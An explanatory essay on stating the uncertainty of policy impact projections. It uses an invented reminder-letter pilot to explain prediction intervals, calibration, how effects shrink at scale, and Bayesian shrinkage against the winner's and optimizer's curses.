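# How AI research assistants should state the uncertainty of impact projections to decision makers

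## What is an impact projection, and what is uncertain about it?

An impact projection estimates the effect that an intervention (a programme, policy or product) would have in a setting, or at a scale, where nobody has measured it. Governments rely on these projections to choose between policies, funders to choose between grants, and managers to decide whether to extend a scheme that worked in one office. AI research assistants, which find and read studies and draft reports for decision makers, now write impact projections too.

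A projection often uses the same number as a study's finding, so the two are easy to confuse. The finding describes what happened to particular people in a particular place, while the projection applies that number to other people and so assumes that the new setting resembles the old one in whatever produced the effect. *Using the Results from Rigorous Multisite Evaluations to Inform Local Policy Decisions* (Orr, Olsen and colleagues, 2019) points out that an evaluation spread over many localities can give an unbiased estimate of the average effect in those localities and still predict the effect in another locality badly.

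### The reminder-letter example

The following example, used throughout, is invented. A town pilots a scheme that sends reminder letters to households that qualify for a benefit. Take-up, the share of eligible households that claim, is 8 percentage points higher than in a comparison group that got no letter. The standard error is 3 points, which is roughly how much the result would vary around its average if the town could repeat the same pilot many times. A city with 100,000 eligible households is considering copying the scheme. The letters would pay for themselves there if take-up rose by at least 2 points, or 2,000 households. The city's benefits manager asks an AI assistant what to expect, and the assistant drafts the answer "8,000 more households".

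The multiplication is correct, and that line may be all the manager reads. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, an interview study of the British debate over a minimum price for alcohol, found that the people who presented the main model's results knew the danger of sounding too certain, but many interviewees still thought the uncertainty had not come across. One academic did not expect ministers to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35", but wanted some acknowledgement that the figure came from a model. Manski (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis*, calls the wider practice of sounding too certain "incredible certitude". Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, a theoretical paper on how programmes fare when they grow, assume a government that takes published estimates at face value. They admit that this is an exaggeration,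 but think it is closer to the truth than a government that sees through every bias. An analyst who leaves out the range misleads the readers of one report, but if a widely used AI model tends to leave it out, the omission recurs in every office that relies on the model, and the errors go in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

### What the figure of 8,000 leaves out

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues define a programme's net effect per person as benefit minus cost, τ = T − C. The scaling gap, Δ, is the average τ across the whole population minus the τ the study estimated, and they split it into six parts. The benefit parts are changes in delivery and in spillovers between people as numbers grow, participants who respond unusually well, and estimation error. The cost parts are economies or diseconomies of scale in recruiting people and in running the programme, and participants who were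 unusually cheap to recruit. The parts can cancel out, and a pilot can understate a full programme's effect, although early effects more often shrink.

Sampling error is the most familiar of these. The pilot observed a limited number of households, and a different sample would have given a different estimate. The standard error of 3 measures only this error. Observing four times as many households would have halved the standard error.

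A larger pilot would not remove bias. If households that received letters told their neighbours about the benefit, take-up in the comparison group would rise and the pilot would understate the effect. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite a pre-school programme in which untreated children gained more than 0.5 standard deviations in cognitive test scores from having treated neighbours. But a pilot that asked for volunteers would probably overstate the effect on everyone else, because people who expect to gain most from a programme are the easiest to enrol.

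The assistant may also have found this pilot because it went well. Suppose ten towns tried letters, the true effect was 5 points in all of them, and each pilot had a standard error of 3. The best of the ten results would average about 9.6 points, even if nobody made a mistake. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. In their model, the bias grows with the number of competing researchers. If a summary mentions only the winning pilot, the manager can't tell how many others there were.

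The projection is also uncertain because the city differs from the place where the letter was tested. Vivalt (2019), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, collected 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme and found that sampling variance made up only 9% of the variation in results. *Generalisability*, a chapter in an online guide to trial design, gives figures from the later, published version: one study's result predicts the direction of a similar study's result 61% of the time, and a naive prediction of its size is likely to be wrong by about 249%. Those evaluations span many countries and programme designs, so they probably overstate how much results would differ between two towns posting much the same letter. The effect of text-message reminders on attendance was also one of the few in Vivalt's 2019 figures whose direction carried over at least 90% of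 the time.

Orr and colleagues studied a problem closer to the manager's. They took three American education trials, each run in many localities, and predicted each locality's result from those of the others. For an official who adopts a programme whenever the predicted effect is above zero, they estimated a 42 to 54% risk of a wrong decision. Noise in the local results accounts for some of that, since it pushes the calculated risk towards 50%. The risk fell to between 15 and 32% when the official required an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, which was higher than all the average effects. Differences between places are therefore most likely to lead to a wrong decision when the expected effect is close to the official's threshold. Adjusting the predictions for the make-up of local schools and pupils made little difference.

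Delivery tends to weaken as a programme grows. In an extreme case, Tennessee gave its poorest districts money to reduce class sizes after a trial of smaller classes had promising results. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues report that the average class went from 26 pupils to 25 and that test scores did not improve. A city's programme could fail less visibly, because letters went to old addresses or the claims office was too small for the extra applications. Vivalt's published paper (2020) found smaller effects in programmes run by governments than in those run by academics or non-governmental organisations, even after controlling for sample size. Costs also change with scale, and sometimes they fall. A large mailing can use envelope-stuffing machines and wholesale prices, which would bring the break-even point below 2 points.

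None of the six parts of Δ covers mistakes by the study's reader. Suppose the pilot measured take-up only among eligible households that were not yet claiming, and the assistant missed that restriction. If 40,000 of the city's 100,000 households already claim, the letters can add claimants only from the other 60,000, and an 8-point increase among those is 4,800 households. An assistant can also reason badly from facts it has read correctly, such as by counting two reports of one pilot as two pilots. The pilot's standard error doesn't account for either mistake.

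### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval is a range computed from one study that reflects only that study's sampling error. For the letters, the 95% confidence interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 3, or about 2.1 to 13.9 points. The 95% means that if the town repeated the pilot many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true average effect among the households it sampled from. Since 2.1 is just above the break-even point of 2, a manager who mistook this interval for the range of likely outcomes in the city would think the letters were almost certain to pay for themselves.

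A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future result with a stated probability, allowing for every source of error. Even a second pilot of the same size in the same town, the easiest future result to predict, needs a wider range than the confidence interval because it will have its own sampling error. The difference between the two results has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), about 4.2, which gives a 95% prediction interval of −0.3 to 16.3 points. *On variation and uncertainty* reports that a 95% confidence interval contains the mean of a same-size repeat study only about 83% of the time. Researchers often expect 95%, a mistake that *Prediction Interval*, a paper on judging repeat studies, calls the "confidence-level misconception", a term from earlier work by Cumming and colleagues.

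Predicting the effect in the city is harder than predicting the result of a repeat of the pilot. With 100,000 households, the city's sampling error hardly matters, but its true effect may differ from the pilot town's. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 4 points. The combined uncertainty is then √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and the 95% prediction interval runs from −1.8 to 17.8. The pilot's confidence interval, though computed correctly, would contain the city's true effect only about 76% of the time. The chance that the letters fail to break even rises from 2%, counting only sampling error, to 12%. Even these figures are too favourable, because they leave out bias, selection and delivery and keep the range centred on 8.

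Statisticians do the same sum when they pool several studies in a meta-analysis. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual prediction interval for the true effect in a new setting, μ̂ ± t√(τ̂² + SE²). Here μ̂ is the average effect, SE is its standard error, τ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of true effects between settings (not the net effect of Al-Ubaydli and colleagues), and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are few studies. More studies drive SE towards zero but don't reduce the real spread between settings, so the confidence interval for the average can become very narrow while the prediction interval for the next city stays wide. A single pilot gives no estimate of that spread, so the 4 points in the letters case would have to come from other studies. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* stresses that those studies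 must also be similar enough to the new setting to be informative about it, which no formula can check.

The two intervals can differ greatly in width. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* pooled early trials of bolus therapy, a drug given as a quick injection after a heart attack. For bleeding in the brain, the 95% prediction interval for the odds ratio in a new trial ran from 0.05 to 3.79, where 1 means no difference from the comparison treatment. This interval was much wider than the one for the average effect, and its upper end represented real harm. But the same calculation gave an 82% probability that the therapy would do better than the comparison in a new trial. In *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting a figure of that kind beside the interval, namely the share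 of comparable studies in which to expect a benefit or harm large enough to matter. For the letters, on the assumptions above, the matching figure is an 88% chance of reaching the break-even point.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

We can't tell from a single outcome whether 88% was the right probability, so we have to check many forecasts together. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a method calibrated if events it gives probability p happen with frequency p. If a calibrated assistant gives each of ten schemes a 70% chance of paying for itself, about seven should do so.

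Coverage applies the same idea to ranges. It is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Out of 100 intervals at the 80% level, about 80 should contain the outcome. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026) asked eleven AI models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions about future events. The best model, since superseded, reached 79.1% coverage, so its ranges were too narrow for the stated confidence.

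Coverage alone is not enough, because a model that always answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" has perfect coverage, as Qin and Andriushchenko note. Projections are therefore also judged on sharpness, which is how narrow their intervals are. A range of 3 to 9 points is sharper than one of −2 to 14. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) give the standard rule in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, which is to make forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. They also observe that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. The manager can therefore see immediately how sharp a projection is, but will learn only years later, from many projections, whether they were calibrated. A single figure such as "8,000 more households" is a range of zero width, so it is as sharp as possible but almost certain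 to miss the actual number.

A forecaster can also be calibrated without being useful. Gneiting and colleagues simulated a weather forecaster who ignores the day's conditions and always issues the long-run distribution. Over 10,000 rounds, this forecaster did as well on the usual calibration check as an ideal forecaster who knew the state of the atmosphere, but its 80% intervals were about 40% wider. The same can happen with the letters. If they would be worth sending in 60 of 100 cities, an assistant that gives every city a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated. A funder who follows it sends letters everywhere and makes the right choice in 60 cities. Another assistant gives 60 of the cities a 90% chance, and the letters are worth sending in 54 of them. It gives the other 40 a 15% chance, and the letters are worth sending in 6. This assistant is just as well calibrated, but a funder who uses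 it to send letters only to the first 60 cities makes the right choice in 88.

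## How much do effects shrink between early studies and use at scale?

Early results usually overstate later ones, but so far the projection for the city has been centred on the pilot's 8 points, as if a new city could expect the pilot town's result. The largest body of evidence on how much effects shrink is about programmes very similar to the letters.

### Government trials and journal papers

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examines nudges, such as reminder letters, which change how a choice is presented but leave the options and financial incentives largely unchanged. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the records of every trial run between 2015 and July 2019 by two American government teams: the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which worked mostly with cities. They excluded trials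 that had no clear control group, offered money or lacked a yes-or-no outcome, which left 126 randomised trials of 241 nudges, covering more than 23 million people. For comparison, they took 26 randomised trials of 74 nudges from academic journals, starting from two existing reviews and applying the same exclusions.

The journal nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and the government nudges by an average of 1.4 points. Control-group take-up was 26.0% in the journal trials and 17.3% in the government trials.

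The 7.3-point gap is not purely an effect of scale, because the government teams tested different nudges from those in the journals. Researchers delivered 28% of the journal nudges in person, while the government teams delivered fewer than 1% that way and relied on emails, letters and postcards. The government teams also reported that their final designs were further from what they had wanted to run. Both sets of results come from trials, with a median of 10,006 people in each treatment group for the government teams and 484 in the journals, and neither set followed a small programme as it grew. "At scale" here therefore means a large trial that an agency will agree to run inside an ordinary public service.

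### How publication inflates the results of small studies

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by low statistical power, which is a small study's poor chance of detecting a modest effect. Suppose, for example, that the letters raise take-up by 3 points in every town, and that many towns run pilots with a standard error of 3 points. A pilot's result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, which here means 5.9 points or more. About 17% of the pilots reach that threshold by luck, and their average result is 7.5 points. If journals publish only those pilots, readers will think the letters work two and a half times as well as they do, even though every town reported its result honestly. If each pilot instead had sixteen times as many households, the standard error would fall to 0.75 points and the threshold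 to 1.5 points. Then 98% of the pilots would be significant, with an average result of 3.0 points, so publishing only those would barely exaggerate the effect.

The journal papers show signs of such a filter. DellaVigna and Linos took the most significant result in each paper and found nine papers within one standard error above the usual significance threshold but only two within one standard error below it. The government trials, where they had every result, showed no such jump. They then fitted a statistical model in which a paper with no significant result is about a tenth as likely to be published as a paper with one, whether because a journal rejected it or because the researchers never wrote it up. (At that rate, the small letter pilots would still average 5.7 points in print.) Without the filter, the model's average for the journal nudges falls from 8.7 to 3.9 points, which closes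 about two-thirds of the gap with the government trials. Versions of the model that also allow for the type of nudge attribute 77% of the gap to the filter and most of the rest to the type of nudge.

Another run of the model went the other way, starting from the government nudges, whose average effect is 1.4 points. Adding the journals' publication filter raised the average that a reader would see to 2.4 points, and adding the journals' small samples as well raised it to 3.4. With small samples and no filter, the average stayed at 1.4, so small studies do not bias an average unless somebody selects among their results. The 16 government trials that became academic papers provide a further check. Their average effect was 1.0 point, no higher than the average for the rest.

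The 70% figure is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. The two-thirds estimate has a standard error of 26 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from about 15% of the gap to all of it. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), an earlier working-paper version of the analysis, concluded that publication bias could account for the full gap.

Some of the journal results were also wrong. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on their research-methods blog Data Colada, read the studies behind the largest effects and found three that they considered invalid. The three largest effects came from an experiment on organic bananas in a Swedish supermarket, which used the previous week's sales as its control group. Another entry credited a school-cafeteria nudge with 27 points, but the study's own data supported only about 5, which included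 the work of a professional chef. DellaVigna and Linos, in *Response to "[106] Meaningless Means #2"*, report that they rechecked the larger half of the journal effects and found one more study that they would rather have left out. Without the three studies that the blog had challenged, the journal average fell to 6.4 points, still more than four times the government figure. The reply gives no new estimate of the share due to publication bias. Mistakes, like chance overestimates, are more common among the most impressive results, so an assistant that searches for the strongest evidence that a programme works will tend to find them.

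### Pilots matched with their own follow-up trials

A fairer test of shrinkage compares early and later studies of the same programme. Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, found 39 pairs of childhood obesity studies, each with a pilot and a larger trial of the same or a similar programme. They looked for features that make a pilot's results look better and that a larger trial is unlikely to keep. In one pair they use as an example, a specialist taught 19 lessons over ten months in the first study, while ordinary class teachers taught 6 lessons over seven weeks in the second.

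Such changes matter because a programme's effect depends on the people who deliver it. In a small study, these can be the people who designed the programme, who know which parts are essential and notice when a session goes badly. A large programme has to hire or borrow staff, gives each of them less training, and has nobody to check on them every week. Staff then shorten or skip some sessions, so participants receive less of the programme and the average effect falls, even though the manual is the same. Letters are easier to deliver consistently than lessons, but a town official who corrects 500 addresses by hand won't do so for 100,000.

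The matched pairs fit this account. The effect fell by 0.33 standard deviations (SD) when experts delivered the pilot but not the larger trial, and by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from no change, when they delivered both. It fell by 0.35 SD when the larger trial dropped extra support for the staff, compared with 0.13 SD when it kept that support. Unrepresentative participants made little measurable difference, but only three pairs had this problem, too few to rule it out as a cause of the shrinkage.

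Two later reviews used the same method. *Impact of risk of generalizability biases in adult obesity interventions* (Beets, von Klinggraeff and colleagues, 2021) examined 114 pairs. Effects fell by an average of 0.41 SD where the larger trial removed a flattering feature, and by 0.15 SD in pairs without one. *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?* (von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues, 2024) examined programmes on smoking, alcohol, violence and sexually transmitted infections. In the 47 pairs that could be analysed, effects fell by an average of 0.38 SD where the larger trial removed a flattering feature, and by 0.24 SD in pairs without one.

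Even where the reviewers found nothing in the pilot that would inflate its results, the larger trials in the 2024 review kept only 33 to 49% of the pilot's effect. Luck can explain part of this drop. Researchers are more likely to win funding for a large trial after an encouraging pilot, so pilots that overestimated the effect by chance are more likely to be followed by one. Weak pilot designs can also explain part of it. In the childhood-obesity review, the larger trials all had comparison groups, but the pilots were not required to have one. Without one, any improvement that would have happened anyway gets counted as an effect.

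If luck and weak design affect all pairs alike, subtracting one fall from the other gives a rough estimate of how much the effect shrinks when a feature that inflates pilot results is removed: 0.26 SD for adult obesity and 0.14 SD for the other health programmes. But nobody assigned the features at random, and programmes that need experts in the pilot may differ in other ways from those that don't. Von Klinggraeff and colleagues call the difference in their data small.

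### When a government takes over delivery

Researchers ran most of the matched trials, whereas a city's letters would come from its benefits office. Vivalt's finding that government programmes had smaller effects allowed for sample size, so it can't simply reflect the inflated results of small studies. Small studies did report larger effects in the same data, possibly because small programmes choose their participants better, evaluators pick programmes they expect to succeed, or large effects are easier to publish. Vivalt explains in *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us* that the data came from academic studies gathered by AidGrade, a non-profit research organisation. Any preference for publishing large effects would still affect the data, so they can't rule out the last explanation.

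Comparisons between governments and charities can also mislead because governments may run different programmes, in places where it is harder to work. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold et al., 2018) avoided this problem by varying only the provider. It randomly assigned either an international non-governmental organisation or the government to manage the contracts of extra fixed-term teachers in primary schools. Test scores rose only under the organisation. Differences between the teachers explained little of this gap. The paper points instead to delays, and to political and bureaucratic opposition that changed how the same contract worked in practice. A pilot gives little warning of such opposition because it is too small to threaten anyone.

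That is one reform in one country, and it was unusually contentious. Few teachers' unions would oppose a simpler programme such as sending reminder letters. But the Kenyan result shows that an effect can disappear entirely even when the programme, the country and the year are the same, so a projection should include the name of the organisation that will deliver the programme and whether it has delivered anything like it before.

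### Who takes part, and what the study counts

Participants in early studies are often unusual, and for nudges the difference that matters seems to be how close they already were to acting. A reminder helps someone who meant to claim a benefit and forgot, but it does little for someone who distrusts the benefits office and nothing for someone who has already claimed. Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Scaling Nudges*, using 123 trials covering more than 20 million people. They used take-up in the control group to measure how willing people were to act without a nudge. Effects grew as control take-up rose towards 30% and shrank beyond that.

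Two studies they cite are close to the letters case. Both tested messages telling people that a government benefit already belonged to them, to encourage claims. One recruited people who were already using a website to get another benefit, and the message raised the share who started a claim by up to 8.9 percentage points. The other used administrative records to find people with low enough incomes, and the share rose by 0.17 points. In the control groups, 5.1 to 7.4% of the website users started a claim, compared with 0.5% of the people from the records. The messages and settings also differed, so motivation may not explain the whole fifty-fold difference in effect. But if the pilot town wrote to people who had contacted its benefits office and the city plans to write to everyone on an income register, the manager should expect a result closer to the second study's.

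Saccardo and colleagues also show that the same intervention can appear to have a large or small effect depending on what the study counts. They reanalysed a trial from early 2021 in which UCLA Health, a Californian hospital system, randomly assigned 187,134 unvaccinated patients to receive or not receive text reminders about COVID-19 vaccination. Within four weeks, reminders had raised vaccination at the hospital system by 2.8 percentage points, but state records showed that vaccination anywhere in California had risen by only 1.0 point. Nearly two-thirds of the extra vaccinations at the hospital system would therefore otherwise have happened elsewhere in the state. By eight weeks, many people in the control group had caught up, so the statewide effect was only 0.5 points, which the trial could not distinguish from zero.

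The patients and messages are the same throughout, so only the measure can explain the drop from 2.8 to 0.5 points. Of the two measures, only the eight-week statewide one was registered in advance. The reminders may still have been worthwhile, since earlier vaccination had value during the pandemic. But a health department that multiplied 2.8 points by the state's population would have projected more than five times the lasting gain. The letters may have the same problem. If the pilot counted claims in the first month, some of its 8 points may come from households that would have claimed in the third month anyway. Those households benefit from getting their money sooner, but they are not additional claimants.

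These findings also complicate the 70% estimate. Among the 123 trials, those run by academics had effects 5.7 points larger than those run by government. The academic trials also had control take-up 14 points higher on average, and were more likely to count only some of the ways a person could act, or to stop counting within a week. Allowing for these differences cut the gap to 3.0 points. Breadth of measurement still mattered after correction for publication bias. The 3.0-point figure and the 70% cannot simply be combined, because the trial samples differ and because small, selectively published studies also tend to have keen participants and narrow measures. The share of the gap attributed to each cause depends on which causes are included in the model.

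### Effects that appear only in a large programme

Some effects change only when a programme is large enough to alter its surroundings. If a scheme coaches 100 unemployed people for interviews and they get jobs that other applicants would have got, a trial records a gain even though employment in the town hasn't changed. If the scheme coaches 10,000 people, they mostly compete with one another, so each participant gains less too. A larger programme can also overload public services. If 8,000 more households apply for a benefit and the claims office hires nobody, every application takes longer, including those from households that would have applied without a letter, and some applicants give up.

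An ordinary trial can miss this entirely. The slower office delays households with and without letters alike, so the difference between the two groups stays the same while both do worse. Researchers can detect the damage only by comparing whole towns that have the programme with whole towns that don't. DellaVigna and Linos say that such wider effects were not a factor in their comparison, so their 7.3-point gap does not measure them. For programmes that train workers or hire teachers in large numbers, the shrinkage they measured may leave out a major cause.

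### Which causes the evidence can separate

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues challenge researchers to measure how much the threats to scaling a programme matter in practice. Researchers have measured some of these threats well. The complete records of the two government teams reveal the effect of selective publication, although the estimate of its exact share of the shrinkage depends on a model. The Kenyan experiment isolates the effect of who provides the programme, and the Californian reminders isolate the effect of which outcome is chosen.

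The remaining causes are hard to separate because they often occur together. More than a third of the pairs in the 2024 review had two or more features that inflate effects, so a fall in the effect could come from the staff, the support or the setting. Volunteers also tend to live near enthusiastic sites, which deliver programmes well. An analyst who sees only a pilot effect of 8 points and a later effect of 3 cannot tell how much of the 5-point drop was due to chance.

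### Programmes that kept their effects

Effects often shrink at scale, but not always. The effect of Pre-K Mathematics, an American pre-school curriculum, held at 0.30 SD when the programme spread across California. In Jamaica, a programme sent visitors to the homes of young children to help mothers play with them in ways that support learning. Some teams that repeated it elsewhere found larger effects than the original study. Because people remember successes, these examples don't show how often effects hold, but they do show that an early result is not always an upper limit.

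The larger data sets contain exceptions too. In the 2024 review, programmes whose research team delivered both the pilot and the larger trial did slightly better in the larger trial. Keeping the research team is seldom possible for a whole city, but the result suggests that shrinkage depends partly on which features of the pilot organisers choose to give up. Saccardo and colleagues advise decision makers to check whether the new population is as willing to act as the original one, and whether the original study measured the outcome that the policy is meant to change. Where both match, they expect results to carry over better, though nobody has yet tested that advice on new programmes.

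A small effect can also be worth having. DellaVigna and Linos note that the nudges behind the 1.4-point average typically cost almost nothing per extra person. They think 1.4 points is probably a lower bound on the effect of behavioural science, partly because an agency that tests several messages can send everyone the best one. Choosing the best of several results brings back the winner's curse, but the overestimate is small with 10,000 people in each group.

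### Is a general discount defensible?

An assistant can't multiply every early result by the same fraction. The government average is 16% of the journal average, which would reduce the pilot's 8 points to 1.3. The matched health trials without flattering features kept 33 to 49% of the early effect, which would give 2.6 to 3.9 points. The letters break even at 2 points, so whether the city sends them would depend on which discount the assistant used.

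Splitting the nudges by type makes matters worse. The averages below come from DellaVigna and Linos, with the number of trials in brackets.

| Type of nudge | Journal papers, points | Government trials, points | Government as share of journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 8.7 (26) | 1.4 (126) | 16% |
| About benefits and programmes | 14.2 (3) | 0.9 (26) | 6% |
| Reminders and planning prompts | 5.0 (11) | 2.5 (49) | 51% |
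| About debts and revenue | 3.6 (4) | 2.4 (30) | 68% |
| Sent as a physical letter | 1.7 (4) | 2.4 (44) | 144% |

A reminder letter about a benefit belongs in three of these rows. Adjusting the pilot's 8 points by the benefits row gives 0.5, by the reminders row 4, and by the letters row 11.5. Most of this variation comes from the journal column, where a row may be based on only three or four trials. The government column ranges only from 0.9 to 2.5. The average result of similar programmes with complete records is therefore a more stable basis for a projection than the ratio between two averages.

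Even that average describes few individual programmes. Half of the government nudges raised take-up by 0.5 points or less, and three-quarters by 1.4 or less, so a typical nudge did worse than the mean and a minority did much better. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes the same point about a well-known reanalysis of published nudges, which put their average effect at 0.04 SD after correcting for publication bias. True effects varied around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3 in one model and 0.5 in another, so the low average doesn't mean that nudges don't work, though many readers took it that way. If effects followed a normal distribution with the smaller spread, about 30% of nudges would have an effect above 0.2 SD, and about 45% would backfire.

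Cutting every estimate by a fixed fraction also fails to account for how much information the early study contained. In DellaVigna and Linos's simulations, selective publication inflated the average estimated effect of government nudges by about 2 percentage points when samples were small and about 1 point when they were large. A pilot with 500 households therefore needs a bigger correction than one with 50,000. A result from a registry that reports every trial needs no correction for selective publication, and applying one would underestimate the effect.

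No general percentage for the shrinkage is therefore defensible, but when an early result comes from a small published study in which the designers delivered the programme to willing participants, the expected effect elsewhere is lower than the one reported, often by half or more. The pilot's 8-point result should count as evidence that letters can work, but the centre of the city's range should start from the effects of similar letters in trials whose organisers reported every result.

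## How can an early result be turned into an honest range?

The city's projection has to combine the pilot's result with the average effect of comparable past programmes (the reference class). Shrinkage does this by moving the pilot's result towards that average, and it moves noisier results further. Besides the pilot's 8 points, the calculation needs four numbers, two of which are judgements in the letters case.

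### Deriving the shrinkage estimate

Let θ be the true effect in the city. We assume that true effects in the reference class follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation τ. The pilot's result, y, differs from θ because of sampling error, with standard error s, and because the true effect in the pilot town may differ from that in the city, with standard deviation d. If these two sources of error are independent, their variances add, so the total noise variance is v = s² + d².

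Now imagine many programmes from this class, each with one pilot. The pilot results vary with variance τ² + v, but only τ² of that comes from real differences between programmes. So when a pilot lands one point above the class average, the true effect is on average only τ²/(τ² + v) of a point above it. Call that fraction w, the pilot's weight. The estimate is then

θ̂ = m + w(y − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + v).

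Bayes' rule gives the same estimate. The probability density of θ, given the pilot, is proportional to exp[−(θ − m)²/2τ² − (y − θ)²/2v]. Completing the square gives a normal curve with mean θ̂ and variance (1 − w)τ², and that variance determines the width of the range. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula, without the term for a change of place, to correct the results of product experiments at Meta.

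### The letters, worked through

The class mean of 1.4 points comes from the complete records of the two American government teams, and the standard error of 3 comes from the pilot. The spread of true effects (τ = 2) and the town-to-city difference (d = 1.5) are assumptions. An earlier calculation used a hypothetical difference of 4 points to show how quickly a range widens. That is too large to use with a spread of 2, because two unrelated programmes drawn at random from such a class would differ by only about 2.8 points (2 × √2), and the effects of the same letter in two towns should differ by less.

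- Pilot's weight: 4/(4 + 9 + 2.25) = 0.26
- Estimate: 1.4 + 0.26 × (8 − 1.4) = 3.1 points
- Standard deviation: √(4 × 0.74) = 1.7 points
- 80% interval: 3.1 ± 1.28 × 1.7, or about 0.9 to 5.3 points

For 100,000 eligible households, that means roughly 3,100 more would claim, with an 80% range of 900 to 5,300. The chance of reaching the 2-point break-even is about 75%. On the same assumptions, the chance that 8,000 or more additional households would claim is about 1 in 400.

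The estimate kept 39% of the pilot's effect, a percentage that was calculated from the evidence and would change with it. If a pilot with sixteen times as many households had also found 8 points, its standard error would be 0.75, its weight 0.59 and the estimate 5.3 points. Even a pilot of unlimited size would give an estimate of only 5.6 points, because the city would still differ from the pilot site.

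### How much the assumptions matter

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Estimate, points | 80% interval | Chance of at least 2 points, to nearest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.1 | 0.9 to 5.3 | 75% |
| Class mean 0.9 (nudges about benefits) | 2.8 | 0.6 to 5.0 | 65% |
| Class mean 2.4 (nudges sent by letter) | 3.9 | 1.7 to 6.1 | 85% |
| Spread of true effects 0.63 | 1.6 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 25% |
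| Spread of true effects 3.71 | 5.0 | 1.8 to 8.2 | 90% |
| No difference between town and city | 3.4 | 1.3 to 5.6 | 80% |
| Town and city both drawn from the class | 2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 | 70% |

The last row corrects a small inconsistency in the simple formula, which treats the pilot town's effect as the city's effect plus some extra variation, and so implies that pilot towns vary more than cities. If both places come from the same class, the pilot should get slightly less weight. The class mean has a standard error of 0.3 points, but including it would barely widen the interval.

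The spread affects the result far more than anything else in the table, and analysts know least about it. Both values shown come from DellaVigna and Linos's (2022) *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"*, which applies several standard methods to the same government trials and estimates the spread at 0.63 points with one method and 3.71 with another. (If the spread were 0.63, the town and city would also differ by less than 1.5, but this hardly changes the answer because the pilot's sampling error is so large.) The estimates differ this much because most of the nudges had very little effect and a few had a large one, a pattern that no single bell curve fits. The assumed 2 is a compromise. An analyst could defend either estimate, but using 0.63 would reverse the recommendation, because the letters would then have only a 25% chance of breaking even.

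An interval of 0.9 to 5.3 is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of the spread used to calculate it. A day of collecting the individual results of the 44 government trials that used letters, and estimating the spread from them, would improve the projection more than a day of debating whether the class mean should be 1.4 or 2.4.

### The optimizer's curse

The best of several noisy results is usually a lucky one, as with the ten towns' pilots. The same bias affects a manager who compares different schemes. If thirty schemes had no effect and each had a pilot with a standard error of 3 points, the best result would still show a gain of about 6 points on average. With only three schemes, it would show about 2.5 points.

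*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this pattern. A manager who picks the option with the highest noisy estimate should expect the result to fall short of that estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. Publishing every pilot result would not remove the problem, because it comes from the manager's own choice rather than from filtering by journals and funders. The expected shortfall is smaller when the options' true values are far apart, because luck then seldom determines which option has the highest estimate. That finding still holds after Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced faulty simulation figures in the original paper.

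*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that a decision can be sound even when the naive estimate of what it will achieve is wrong. This holds when all the estimates are equally noisy, because shrinkage then moves them all by the same proportion and keeps their order. When some estimates are much noisier than others, relying on the naive estimates also leads to worse decisions.

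In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among thirty options whose true effects all came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved. The evaluator's estimates had errors of about 50 lives for half the options and about 200 for the other half. Over ten thousand runs, the evaluator who picked the highest raw estimate chose a poorly measured option 93% of the time, and usually this was a mistake. Ignoring the poorly measured half would have saved nearly twice as many lives. The shrinkage formula gives the two groups' estimates weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With those weights, the evaluator mostly chose well-measured options, was right in about three-quarters of the runs, and did better than with any of the other rules.

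Correct shrinkage removes the curse because the shrunken estimate already allows for the tendency of high results to be lucky. Among all the programmes in the class whose pilots showed 8 points with a standard error of 3, some have true effects above 3.1 points and some below, but the average is 3.1. That average doesn't change if a manager picks one of them because 8 was the highest result on the list. The same reasoning applies to programmes that showed 5 points or 12. So the shrunken estimates of the chosen programmes will be right on average, whatever rule the manager uses to pick among the results.

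Mudd and colleagues prove this formally for cases where each result belongs to a different programme from the class. It fails if somebody tested one programme repeatedly and passed on only the successes. If 8 points was the best result from ten towns' pilots of the same letter, and the other nine results are lost, the assumptions above imply an effect of about 2.2 points instead of 3.1. If the other nine results can be found, the analyst should use all ten.

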